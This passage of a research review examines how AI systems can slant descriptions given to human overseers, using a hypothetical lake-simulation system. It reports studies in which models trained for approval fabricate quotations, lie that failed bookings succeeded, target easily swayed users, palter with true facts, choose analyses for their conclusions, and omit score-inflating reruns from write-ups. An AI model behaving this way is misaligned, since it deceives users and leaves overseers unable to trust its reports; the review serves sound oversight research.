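The improvement was large, but it depended on conditions an official would not usually have. The researchers had listed in advance what each explanation could and could not support, and nobody has such a list for a simulation with thousands of variables. They also required the chatbot users to ask at least five questions about each practice applicant, but an official who suspects nothing may not ask any.

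### Ballot questions

Ballot measures are a real-world parallel. Most voters rely on a title and summary instead of reading the full text, and the official who writes these may have an interest in the result. In 1997 campaigners in Houston collected signatures for a measure to bar the city from discriminating against anyone, or giving anyone preferential treatment, on the basis of race or sex. On the ballot, the city instead asked voters whether to end affirmative action for women and minorities in city employment and contracting. The two texts describe much the same policy. Voters rejected the measure, but since everyone saw the same ballot, the result does not show how the campaigners' own text would have done.

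Burnett and Kogan (2015) ran a survey experiment, reported in *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?*, that showed different respondents different descriptions of the same ballot measure. The description affected how people voted when they had little other information, but most of the effect disappeared when they also had information such as the rival campaigns' arguments.

A disambiguation query resembles the condition in which the wording mattered. Voters learn something about a controversial ballot measure from campaigners, newspapers and endorsements before they see the ballot. An official who receives a query from a lake system has no such campaign to learn from, and the system's description may be the only account of the plan that exists.

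### What reduces framing

The simplest remedy is to state the gains and the losses together. In an experiment by James Druckman, which Kühberger describes, the certain option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the framing effect disappeared. Kühberger adds that either the second verb or the second number could have caused this. Gaines included a similar combined version in his pandemic survey, but the certain option was more popular in that version than in either of the others, when one would expect its popularity to fall between them. A text that gives both sides can therefore still be slanted, and a designer would have to test it before using it as the neutral standard.

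People are also harder to steer when they see competing descriptions. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman gave people competing arguments about issues such as a hate group's request to hold a rally. Arguments of similar strength tended to cancel out, while a strong argument beat a weak one even when people saw the weak one more often. Across the experiments Amsalem and Zoizner collected, framing had only small effects when people saw competing frames.

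Framing also has less effect when researchers make people deliberate or let them experience the thing described. Shoppers rate beef more highly when it is labeled 80% lean than when it is labeled 20% fat, but in studies of this kind the difference shrinks or vanishes once people have tried the product. An official can't experience a lake that doesn't exist yet, but could visit one where a similar exchange of species has already taken place.

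Medicine routinely applies several of these ideas in patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that set out the options for a treatment or test, with the benefits and harms of each. The international standards for these aids call for giving chances in both positive and negative terms, such as survival and death rates side by side. A Cochrane review by Stacey and colleagues (2024) combined 209 trials of decision aids. Patients who used one scored about 12 points higher on a 100-point knowledge scale than patients who had the usual care, and they were nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. The trials show that people can absorb a balanced account of a difficult choice, but they provide less evidence about framing because few of them compared differently worded versions of the same aid.

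The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling, which uses balanced briefings on public policy. Organisers invite a random sample of citizens, send them briefing materials that advisers from opposing sides have checked, and ask for their opinions before and after a weekend of discussion. Opinions often change, but participants also talk to one another and question experts, so the change cannot be attributed to the briefing alone.

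Both methods rely on people who already know the subject well enough to notice what a draft leaves out. In the lake case, advocates of clear water and advocates of native species could check the system's description together, if someone could read the simulation for them. The text they agreed on could still omit a fact that neither side cared about.

### When the question creates the answer

Some psychologists reject the assumption behind all these remedies, that people have an answer and a bad description keeps them from giving it. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a larger prize. When asked to choose, many took the safer bet. When asked to name a price for each, the same people often put a higher price on the riskier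 one. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the riskier bet higher in every pair in which they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

Someone who prefers one bet when choosing and the other when pricing has no obvious "real" preference that either method distorted. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out what they want only when someone asks them, using whatever the question brings to mind. If so, looking for the neutral description of a lake is a mistake, because people have no existing answer for it to reveal. Kühberger describes a related argument by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez about Agamemnon, who can see killing his daughter as obeying a goddess or as murder. Each description gives him different reasons, and Bermúdez thinks it can be rational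 to judge the act differently under each, even for someone who knows that both describe the same act.

This objection is strongest where the options are nearly equal. In the disease problem, both programmes save 200 people on average, so a small change in wording can decide which one people choose. Many other answers are more stable. The meta-analysis of similar problems found a gap of 22 points, which is compatible with as many as 78% of people giving the same answer to both texts. An official who has spent a career protecting native fish would presumably refuse the plan in any wording that mentioned the loss of 51 species.

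Tversky and Kahneman found that people were very surprised to learn that their two reasonable-looking answers had left them with the worse pair of bets. Such people have at least one preference that neither wording created, which is to treat the same outcome the same way, but it doesn't always settle which answer they should keep. Gaines recounts that public-health officials responded with "embarrassed silence" when Tversky showed them how they had contradicted themselves over the disease problem.

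A system can still learn from answers that change with the wording, provided it can detect the change. A lake system could send the cheerful text to some officials and the blunt text to others, and delete a candidate goal only if the two groups agreed. By a standard calculation, it would need about 80 officials per text to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 63% and 41%. Disagreement would show that the answers did not yet establish what people meant, and the system could keep both goals. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because if both texts left out the 51 species, officials might consistently approve the plan and still be wrong about it.

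### What the official meant and what the official wants

In the framing experiments, people state a preference about a case they have only just encountered. A disambiguation query, at least on paper, asks instead what somebody meant when they set the goal. If the experts who labelled the training lakes were thinking of native species, that was true before the system described the case, and no description can change it. A misleading description can still produce a wrong answer, but other evidence, such as the experts' notes or the law under which the water office restores lakes, can expose the mistake. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, an earlier intention is a fact about the environment, so a system could in principle learn it through an uninfluenceable process. If the description itself creates the answer, the system can't learn it that way unless the designers fix the description in advance.

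However, the earlier intention may not cover the case, since the experts may never have considered clear water and native species separately. The correct answer to "which did you mean?" would then be "neither", and an official who has to say yes or no will make up an answer on the spot, much as the people in the interviews did with the AI explanations. A query could offer "we never considered this" as a response, like the option "cannot tell from this explanation" in the test with 316 people. The system could then treat what the official decides next as a new decision, not as evidence about the old goal. A new decision calls for a fuller description and perhaps a more senior official.

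Even when experts had a clear intention, it may be the wrong thing to ask about. Suppose they did mean clear water, because it had never occurred to them that a plan might achieve it by replacing the fish. If they reported that intention faithfully, the system would go ahead with the plan, although they would be horrified by the result. Asking what they want now, after describing the losses to them, would stop the plan but also give the describer more influence over their answer. KWIK learning doesn't address this choice, because it assumes that the correct hypothesis stays the same throughout the questioning.

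## Experiments on AI systems rewarded for approval or told to persuade

Researchers wrote the texts in most of the experiments on framing and omission. Whether an AI system would write the cheerful text without being told to depends on its training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval and measured whether people became better or worse at judging the models' work. The study seemed to be the first clear demonstration with human evaluators that rewarding approval can unintentionally make wrong answers more convincing. A later inspection of the code weakened that conclusion, though less for the lake case than for ordinary chatbots.

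### Wrong answers that win approval

One task was reading comprehension. The model received a question about a long story, with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. RLHF usually relies on a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an output. Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' replies. Afterwards, 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story and earned twice as much for a correct judgement.

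The other task was programming. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded a program for passing the two simplest official tests, out of an average of 34 per problem.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training | Judgements that were mistaken, before and after training |
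|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% | 40.8% and 48.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% | 42.9% and 58.5% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% and 47.9% | 31.3% and 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of these settings. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model's training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't reduced their effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of apparent correctness, the models misled people far less often.

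On the stories, the trained models invented quotations and statistics that people believed, while the original models sometimes invented nonsensical ones. The trained models also quoted real passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and they no longer switched to arguing for the other option halfway through. A describer that never lies can't invent statistics, but it can still choose which passages to quote, and an evaluator who checks those quotations against the story will find that they are real.

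The programming models' incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the code and relied on their own tests, which the code passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its code was clear enough that evaluators could easily find the error. The clear-water plan similarly passes a simple count of species.

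### What the graders could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found two problems in the code for the reading task. The training program cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the answers and the argument but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. A model trained this way can do little except guess an answer and argue well for it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

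Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas under the original setup it had stayed near 50%. This makes the reading results poor evidence about ordinary chatbot training, but it doesn't refute them entirely, because they corrected only the setting with Chatbot Arena votes and didn't repeat the human study. The corrected model still got 28% of answers wrong, and those answers may or may not have become more convincing. The code for the programming experiment had milder faults. It cut off about a third of the problems, and it limited program length so tightly that the limit alone may have encouraged dense code.

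The first author of the original paper replied that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges could check an argument against other information.

A chatbot developer can usually remove the problem by giving the reward model the story. A water office can't do the same for an official who can't read the simulation. The lake system also differs from these models because it has the whole simulation and could describe it truthfully. Neither paper reports the experiment that would match this case most closely, in which the model reads the full story and the grader reads only the model's argument.

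Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a similar imbalance in a simulated shop. An AI assistant had information about each product's features, while the buyer saw only the price and had to ask about the rest. They compared a small Llama 3 model before and after RLHF that rewarded buyers' immediate satisfaction. When the assistant's data showed that a product lacked the feature the buyer wanted, the share of replies claiming that it had the feature rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the data didn't show whether the product had the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. A separate multiple-choice test suggested that training had changed the model's claims much more than its estimates of what was true.

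Those claims are falsehoods, but Liang and colleagues also measured paltering, or misleading people with true statements. Their example is an assistant that praises a fund's past returns and omits its high risks. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop, slightly more than unsupported claims did. Before training, a paltering reply lowered the value of the buyer's purchase by 0.49 on their scale, about as much as an unsupported claim did. After training, it lowered the value by 0.89, more than any other tactic they measured.

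This is the most direct evidence here for the theoretical prediction that rewarding approval encourages omission, but it has two weaknesses. First, an AI judge labelled the replies. It usually matched the majority of human labellers, but they agreed little with one another about what counted as misleading. Second, paltering rose by only 7.9% and 4.1% on two other sets of tasks.

### Tailoring the text to the reader

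The models that Wen and colleagues trained had no information about the evaluator who would read their arguments, but a system that serves the same people repeatedly can learn which of them are easy to please. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

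In one task, the assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another task, where a user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks.

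Williams and colleagues also simulated conversations about personal problems in which only 2% of users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful habits. The assistant learned to do this with those users while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It recognised them from background details, even when those details didn't describe them as gullible. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

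A lake system could similarly send the cheerful text only to officials whose earlier answers suggested it would sway them. If 2% of descriptions were slanted, an auditor who read 50 at random would have a 36% chance of seeing no slanted ones.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. A water office that penalised only false statements could similarly end up with descriptions that were slanted but contained nothing false. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much either, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

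This study shows what training does when some people give such ratings, but not how many real people give them, because all its users were language models. Williams and colleagues argue that even a small minority would be enough for training to have this effect.

### Persuading with facts

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what works when a model is openly trying to persuade. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with one of 19 models. Compared with a control group, models told only to "Be as persuasive as you can" moved opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction.

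Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per claim. Giving the model information about the participant added less than one point, which suggests that knowing a reader's age and politics helps only a little. This doesn't contradict the targeting in the simulated conversations, where users differed sharply in what they rewarded.

About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims could have caused the increase in persuasion, so Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information. This did not make it more persuasive, but the test was mild because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims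 by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the conditions, though, inaccurate claims had no additional effect on persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

Persuasion therefore seems to come mainly from selecting many facts that favour one side. A describer limited to true statements would probably lose little persuasive power as long as it had enough favourable facts, and a simulation with 5,000 variables would provide plenty. Its effect might still be smaller than these figures, because a query usually contains a fixed text rather than a conversation. The researchers report that a 200-word message moved opinions by about 7 points, while conversations with the same models moved them by over 10.

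In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 versions of language models six facts about a decision, three in favour and three against, and asked for a short summary. They kept the facts the same under two sets of instructions. One set was neutral. The other gave the model a role in an institution with an aim, such as encouraging people to take up a financial product, but did not tell it to mislead.

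When given an aim, the models still included 98.5% of the unfavourable facts, compared with 99.6% under neutral instructions, but they changed the order and wording. The share of pairs in which a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one rose by about 11 percentage points. The wording shift was equivalent to one mention in five changing from neutral to favourable, as when a maximum cost of $8,900 becomes "just $8,900". All 12 versions, including GPT-5.4, showed the wording effect, and it was strongest in the reasoning version of DeepSeek v4. Summaries of legal decisions showed almost no slant.

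The models may have omitted so little because six facts fit easily into a summary. Someone who reduces 5,000 variables to six has already made the most important selection. If the list includes "51 of 63 native species disappear", the official will probably read about it, though perhaps late in the text and in gentle words. The result from Giannouris and colleagues provides little reassurance about what a system would leave out if it compiled the list itself.

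A system could also practise its descriptions on simulated officials. Cheng and You found that a small model trained to persuade one AI reader also became more persuasive to other AI readers. They asked 45 people to check whether the AI readers' changes of mind looked reasonable, but this is weaker evidence than if the model had persuaded those people themselves.

### Readers who never learn the outcome

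An official might learn to distrust a system whose descriptions are repeatedly misleading. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions about subjects such as physics and probability. In one of their experiments, 420 students answered the questions and then received advice from an AI assistant on five of them. In the first four rounds, the assistant always supported the right answer for some students and always supported the wrong answer for others. In the fifth round, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given and was, on average, 95% sure of.

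Among students who discussed the questions with the assistant and learned the correct answer after each round, 67% gave in to the previously helpful assistant and 21% to the unhelpful one, which had been wrong every time. Among those who never learned the correct answers, 38% gave in to the helpful assistant and 48% to the unhelpful one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also shows how much more persuasive an explanation makes a false answer. In the final round, 42% of students who had a conversation with the assistant switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only a line naming an answer as correct. Argument did give students some protection. In the earlier rounds without feedback, students who were given arguments accepted 81% of the true answers that the assistant argued for and 48% of the false ones, while students who saw only the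 line accepted false answers at least as often as true ones. This protection may not extend to a description that is true but selective, because such a description contains no false claim for the reader to catch.

The lake case is closer to the condition without feedback, but officials could practise on simulated lakes and learn afterwards what each description had left out. Jones and colleagues found that people became harder to mislead with roughly this kind of practice and feedback.

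Warning people takes less effort than giving them practice. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers warned people that models may "present information in a biased or selective way". A more specific version also told them which side the AI had been instructed to argue for. A water office could print the general warning on every query, but it usually couldn't give the specific one, because perhaps nobody knows which candidate goal the system favours. Even with both warnings, the official wouldn't learn about the 51 species from them.

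### From what is true to what someone meant

No participant in these experiments had to say which goal they had meant. The reading, programming, shopping and physics tasks have known right answers, and the political experiments compare people's opinions before and after a conversation. An official's answer to a disambiguation query depends both on what they think the plan does and on what they meant by a healthy lake. The experiments are mainly evidence about the first.

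These experiments provide much less evidence about whether a description can change what people think they meant. This matters most for an official who had never separated the two candidate goals, because a description that mentions only water clarity could settle which one they think they meant. Researchers could adapt Hackenburg and colleagues' before-and-after design by asking officials to write down what makes a lake healthy, showing them a description, and asking again. If the stated criteria moved towards the system's preferred goal, the description would have changed the officials' view of what they wanted as well as their understanding of the plan.

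The incentives also differ. RLHF rewards approval, but a designer can give a system the same reward whether the person says yes or no. This removes the direct reward for getting the plan approved, but a general-purpose model keeps any habits it learned elsewhere. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one of their tasks often carried over to others. A model that had learned to reassure shoppers might also describe lakes reassuringly.

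*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much those tactics change what people believe and do. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India, and participants have real stakes in the outcome. An experiment on disambiguation queries would need both measurements.

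## Audits of how AI systems summarise and report in ordinary use

The models in those experiments were rewarded for pleasing people or told to persuade them. Most AI summaries are instead written because someone asked for a shorter version of a document. Nobody wants that version slanted, although earlier training for approval may still affect it. Researchers can audit such summaries by comparing each one with its source to see how often the content shifts and in which direction.

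### How often the tone changes

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) examined four language models' summaries of 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases, averaged over the models and both kinds of text. Three of the models each changed the label of about 15% of the reviews, while Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini changed 34.5%.

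Averaging their detailed figures over the four models gives the following directions.

| Change from source to summary | News interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 10.8% | 4.3% |
| Neutral to negative | 7.9% | 0.6% |
| Positive to neutral | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Negative to positive | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Positive to negative | 0.1% | 0.8% |

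The models mostly toned down bad news in the news and praise in the reviews, though they also made many neutral interviews sound negative. They had no general tendency to be cheerful, and complete reversals were rare. A lake summary written this way would differ from both the cheerful text and the blunt one. It might say that the plan "improves clarity and alters the species composition", and an official could easily approve that without realising that 51 native species disappear.

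Some of the 21.86% is probably not distortion. In an example from Alessa and colleagues, a customer praises a tablet's apps and weight, complains about its storage and battery, and ends by returning it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. Negative seems the better label, since the customer was disappointed enough to send the tablet back.

Alessa and colleagues tested whether summaries favour the start of a text by splitting each source into three equal parts and calculating how similar the summary was to each, on a scale where identical meanings score 1. They counted a summary as tilted if it was closer to the first part than to the middle by more than 0.05, and found this in 5.94% of cases. This too is a rough measure, because people often state their topic at the start. But if summaries do favour the start, the order in which a simulation lists its results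 could affect which ones reach the official.

The study also tested 18 ways of reducing these problems, and none fixed them all. With the model Llama-3-8B on product reviews, the best method for tone made the model less likely to use negative words. It lowered the share of changed labels from 14.5% to 13.6%, or about nine reviews in a thousand, which could be chance. It also raised the share of tilted summaries from 7.0% to 18.4%. Even if it worked, it would be a poor remedy in the lake case, since a model that avoids negative words will struggle to report an extinction. Summarising each third of the text separately made the summaries cover their sources more fully, but more of them then tilted towards the start. Telling the model to be unbiased and to keep the original sentiment made little difference to tone.

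All four models were small or already old in 2025. The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), gives higher averages of 26.42% for changes of tone and 10.12% for the tilt. It adds one small model, Qwen3-4B, and one large open-source model, Gemma-3-27B, but no leading commercial system from 2025. Newer systems may do better. Under neutral instructions, the models that Giannouris and colleagues tested in 2026 left out almost none of the unfavourable facts, though they had only six facts to summarise.

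### When the source repeats itself

In *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) audited the AI summaries that Amazon shows above its customer reviews. They argue that fake reviews influence these summaries more than genuine ones do, because the summaries pick out themes that many reviews share and fake reviews are more alike. Sellers who manipulated their reviews got more positive summaries than other sellers with similar average ratings, and their sales ranks improved more once Amazon introduced the summaries. Zhai and Ching could not observe which reviews were fake, so they relied on several indirect indicators, which gave consistent results.

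Repetition can have this effect without anyone cheating. The lake simulation might produce thousands of encouraging numbers by recording water clarity at every depth for every month, but list the lost species only once. A summariser that gives space to whatever recurs would then write mostly about clarity. Designers could check for this by deleting duplicate or closely related variables and seeing whether the summary changes.

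### What altered summaries do to readers

Alessa and colleagues also had 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. The researchers had chosen summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, so the test shows how much a complete reversal can sway readers but doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary summary. In the first version of the study, only 1.8% of review summaries went from negative to positive. If only those summaries affected purchases, each by the same 32 points, the average effect over all reviews would be about 0.6 percentage points.

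In *First Impressions*, 278 people rated four products on a five-point scale after reading the seller's description, and again after reading an AI summary and a set of customer reviews in either order. The researchers reversed the judgements in real Amazon summaries by hand, changing "easy to use" to "difficult to use", for example. For an average starting rating, their estimates imply that reading a negative summary before the reviews lowered the rating by about 1.5 points, while reading a positive one first raised it by only about 0.3, probably because the seller's description had left little room for improvement. When people read the reviews first, the estimated effects were about 0.6 and 0.2 points.

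If officials react similarly, a describer would raise the chance of approval more by leaving out bad news than by adding good news. Customer reviews had about as much influence when people read them after a summary as before it, so people could still correct a first impression by reading the source. The water official usually has no readable source. Both experiments asked people whether they liked a product, not what they had meant by an instruction, so they don't provide an estimate of how often a summary would change the answer to a disambiguation query.

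### Conclusions that outgrow the evidence

A summary can keep the tone of its source and still claim more than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific abstracts and articles they came from. They checked whether the summaries broadened results in any of three ways: dropping the quantity or group a result applied to, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that a procedure on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients who had no conventional options left. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option" for such patients.

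For 100 medical abstracts, the shares of texts with at least one broad conclusion were as follows.

| Text | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Given the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of only 3. Random errors would have been more evenly split, as they may have been in the older Claude 2, which broadened the conclusions of 10 of 200 abstracts and narrowed those of 13.

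Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely in every model they tried it on except Claude. They speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as people told not to think of an elephant think of one, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, did help. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7, a typical setting for a chatbot.

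People also exaggerate when they summarise research, so a fair audit should compare AI summaries with human ones. Peters and Chin-Yee did this for 100 medical articles, using summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. But experts writing for other experts are a demanding standard, and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

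The definition of overgeneralising is also strict. It includes changing "was associated with" to "is associated with", although few readers would act differently because of that change. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were true. Omitting a restriction can matter much more than changing a tense. Suppose the lake's native fish survive in the simulation only if summers stay cool. The summary "The plan preserves native fish" would then omit the condition the official most needed to know, and the official would have no way to tell that it was missing.

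The newer models in this audit mostly did worse than the older ones, but they date from early 2025, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued. Claude's good results show that the trend was not inevitable.

### The same data under different labels

In the audits so far, the AI systems worked from a finished text. A lake system also has to analyse its simulation before it can describe anything, and that analysis can introduce slant. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four recent AI agents identical data under different labels and recorded 1,800 analyses.

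In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 invented health records and had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was a COVID-19 vaccine in some runs, alcohol in others and an unnamed "X" in the rest. In the data, the exposure caused cancer, and a sound analysis showed that it raised the odds by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9. But an agent could adjust for medication and clinic visits that came after the exposure, which hid much of the harm. Beforehand, all four agents had rated alcohol as the most likely cause of cancer and the vaccine as the least likely.

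Three of the four agents consistently found harm when the label was alcohol and mostly failed to find it when the label was the vaccine. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the faulty adjustment in 6% of alcohol runs and 66% of vaccine runs. After running the sound analysis, it ran an average of 1.1 more commands for alcohol and 4.5 more for the vaccine. GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred the faulty adjustment. Yang found similar patterns when the agents looked for fraud in an election labelled American or Venezuelan, and when they forecast an invasion of Taiwan or Cyprus. The election labels also affected GPT-5.6 Sol.

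Relying on prior knowledge is not always a mistake, and a doctor would also want stronger evidence before blaming a vaccine. To distinguish sensible caution from choosing a method for its result, Yang built a second set of medical data in which the exposure was harmless and the same faulty adjustment made it look harmful. An agent that adjusted for later clinic visits because it thought this was the right method for vaccines should have done so again. Instead, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash preferred the faulty adjustment in 20% and 12% of alcohol runs, respectively, and in no vaccine runs. They seem to have chosen the method partly for the answer it gave. Yang calls this evidence suggestive, and Claude Opus 4.8 did not repeat its error in the second set.

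GLM-5.2 found the vaccine's harm more often when the instructions were clearer. It did so in 12% of runs with the original task, 28% when Yang specified that the question was about the total effect, and 46% when the instructions also pointed out which measurements came after the exposure. For alcohol, the rate was 100% with all three versions of the instructions. Yang designed the data so that plausible choices would lead to different conclusions, so these rates are probably higher than in routine work.

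An official who asks about a lake wants to know what the simulation contains, not the system's prior assumptions about clear water. To check for those assumptions, a water office could use Yang's method and run the analysis twice, once with the real labels and once with "native" and "introduced" replaced by "group A" and "group B". If the loss of 51 species featured prominently in only one of the two reports, the labels would have affected the analysis. The test would not catch a fact that both reports left out.

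### Write-ups that omit the failure

The closest match to the cheerful text comes from an evaluation of AI agents as researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and a strong existing method to beat. Epoch AI compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

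The write-ups gave a different impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better scores. This makes a useless method look good, because the best of ten equally good runs scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. Fable 5's working notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups explained their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that the texts "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both.

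Most audits compare only a source and a summary, which cannot establish why a fact is missing. Owen and Bye also had the agents' transcripts, in which both agents had acknowledged that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. This rules out the most innocent explanation, that the information never came up. Even so, Owen and Bye could not tell how far the behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Two write-ups of one task are also weak evidence of how common such omissions are. GPT-6 Astra, a later model whose training data probably included the human method, based its own solution on that method and did not mention it either.

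Epoch AI's researchers found all this by checking each result themselves, which the water official can't do. If a lake system tried forty versions of a plan and described only the luckiest simulation, the official would have no reason to ask about the other thirty-nine.

### The questions agents put to their users

An audit of disambiguation queries would have to examine the questions as well as the descriptions. The Anthropic figures mentioned earlier show how often Claude Code stops to ask, but not which options it offers, whether it recommends one, or how often users follow the recommendation.

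Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, provide some evidence on a related problem, the choices an agent makes without asking. They watched eight people plan how to restock a food warehouse with an agent that paused after each step and explained what it had done. One participant noted that the agent did not explain why it had picked one option over the others. Participants were often unsure what to question, and all eight wanted a "second pair of eyes" to point out problems they had not thought of. Three found it hard to turn their goals into instructions at the start, which left important decisions to the agent.

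Sabouri and colleagues then built an agent that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. Users can question each step and try alternatives. In a test with 16 people, participants caught errors they would have missed by checking only the finished spreadsheet. A rule like this gives the agent less choice about what to raise. It works because spreadsheet users can look at the cells themselves. It would help the official less, because each step of the lake simulation would come with another description to take on trust.

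Companies that run such agents could measure the influence of a recommendation fairly easily by attaching the word "recommended" to a randomly chosen option in a sample of low-risk questions. Any difference in how often users picked an option with and without the label would be due to the label. Counting how often users accept the agent's own recommendations would not be enough, because the agent may simply recommend the better option. Companies could test the effect of the options' order by randomising that too. Someone would still have to examine the case independently to learn whether a better option was missing from the list.

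## Rival describers in debate and AI criticism

Another AI system could do that independent examination. Before the official answers a query, a rival would read the same simulation and the first system's description, and earn its reward by exposing what the description left out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems in roughly this way. In their method, two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most useful true information. Only one can win, so each gains by pointing out the other's errors.

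In the lake example, the first system submits the cheerful text, promising "a stable community of 63 species, including native fish". The rival replies that only 12 of those species are native and that the lake has 63 native species today. An engineer can look up both numbers, so the first system gains nothing by denying them. It may add that the newcomers feed the same birds, which the rival can also check. The official still hasn't opened the simulation but now knows the one number on which the candidate goals differ.

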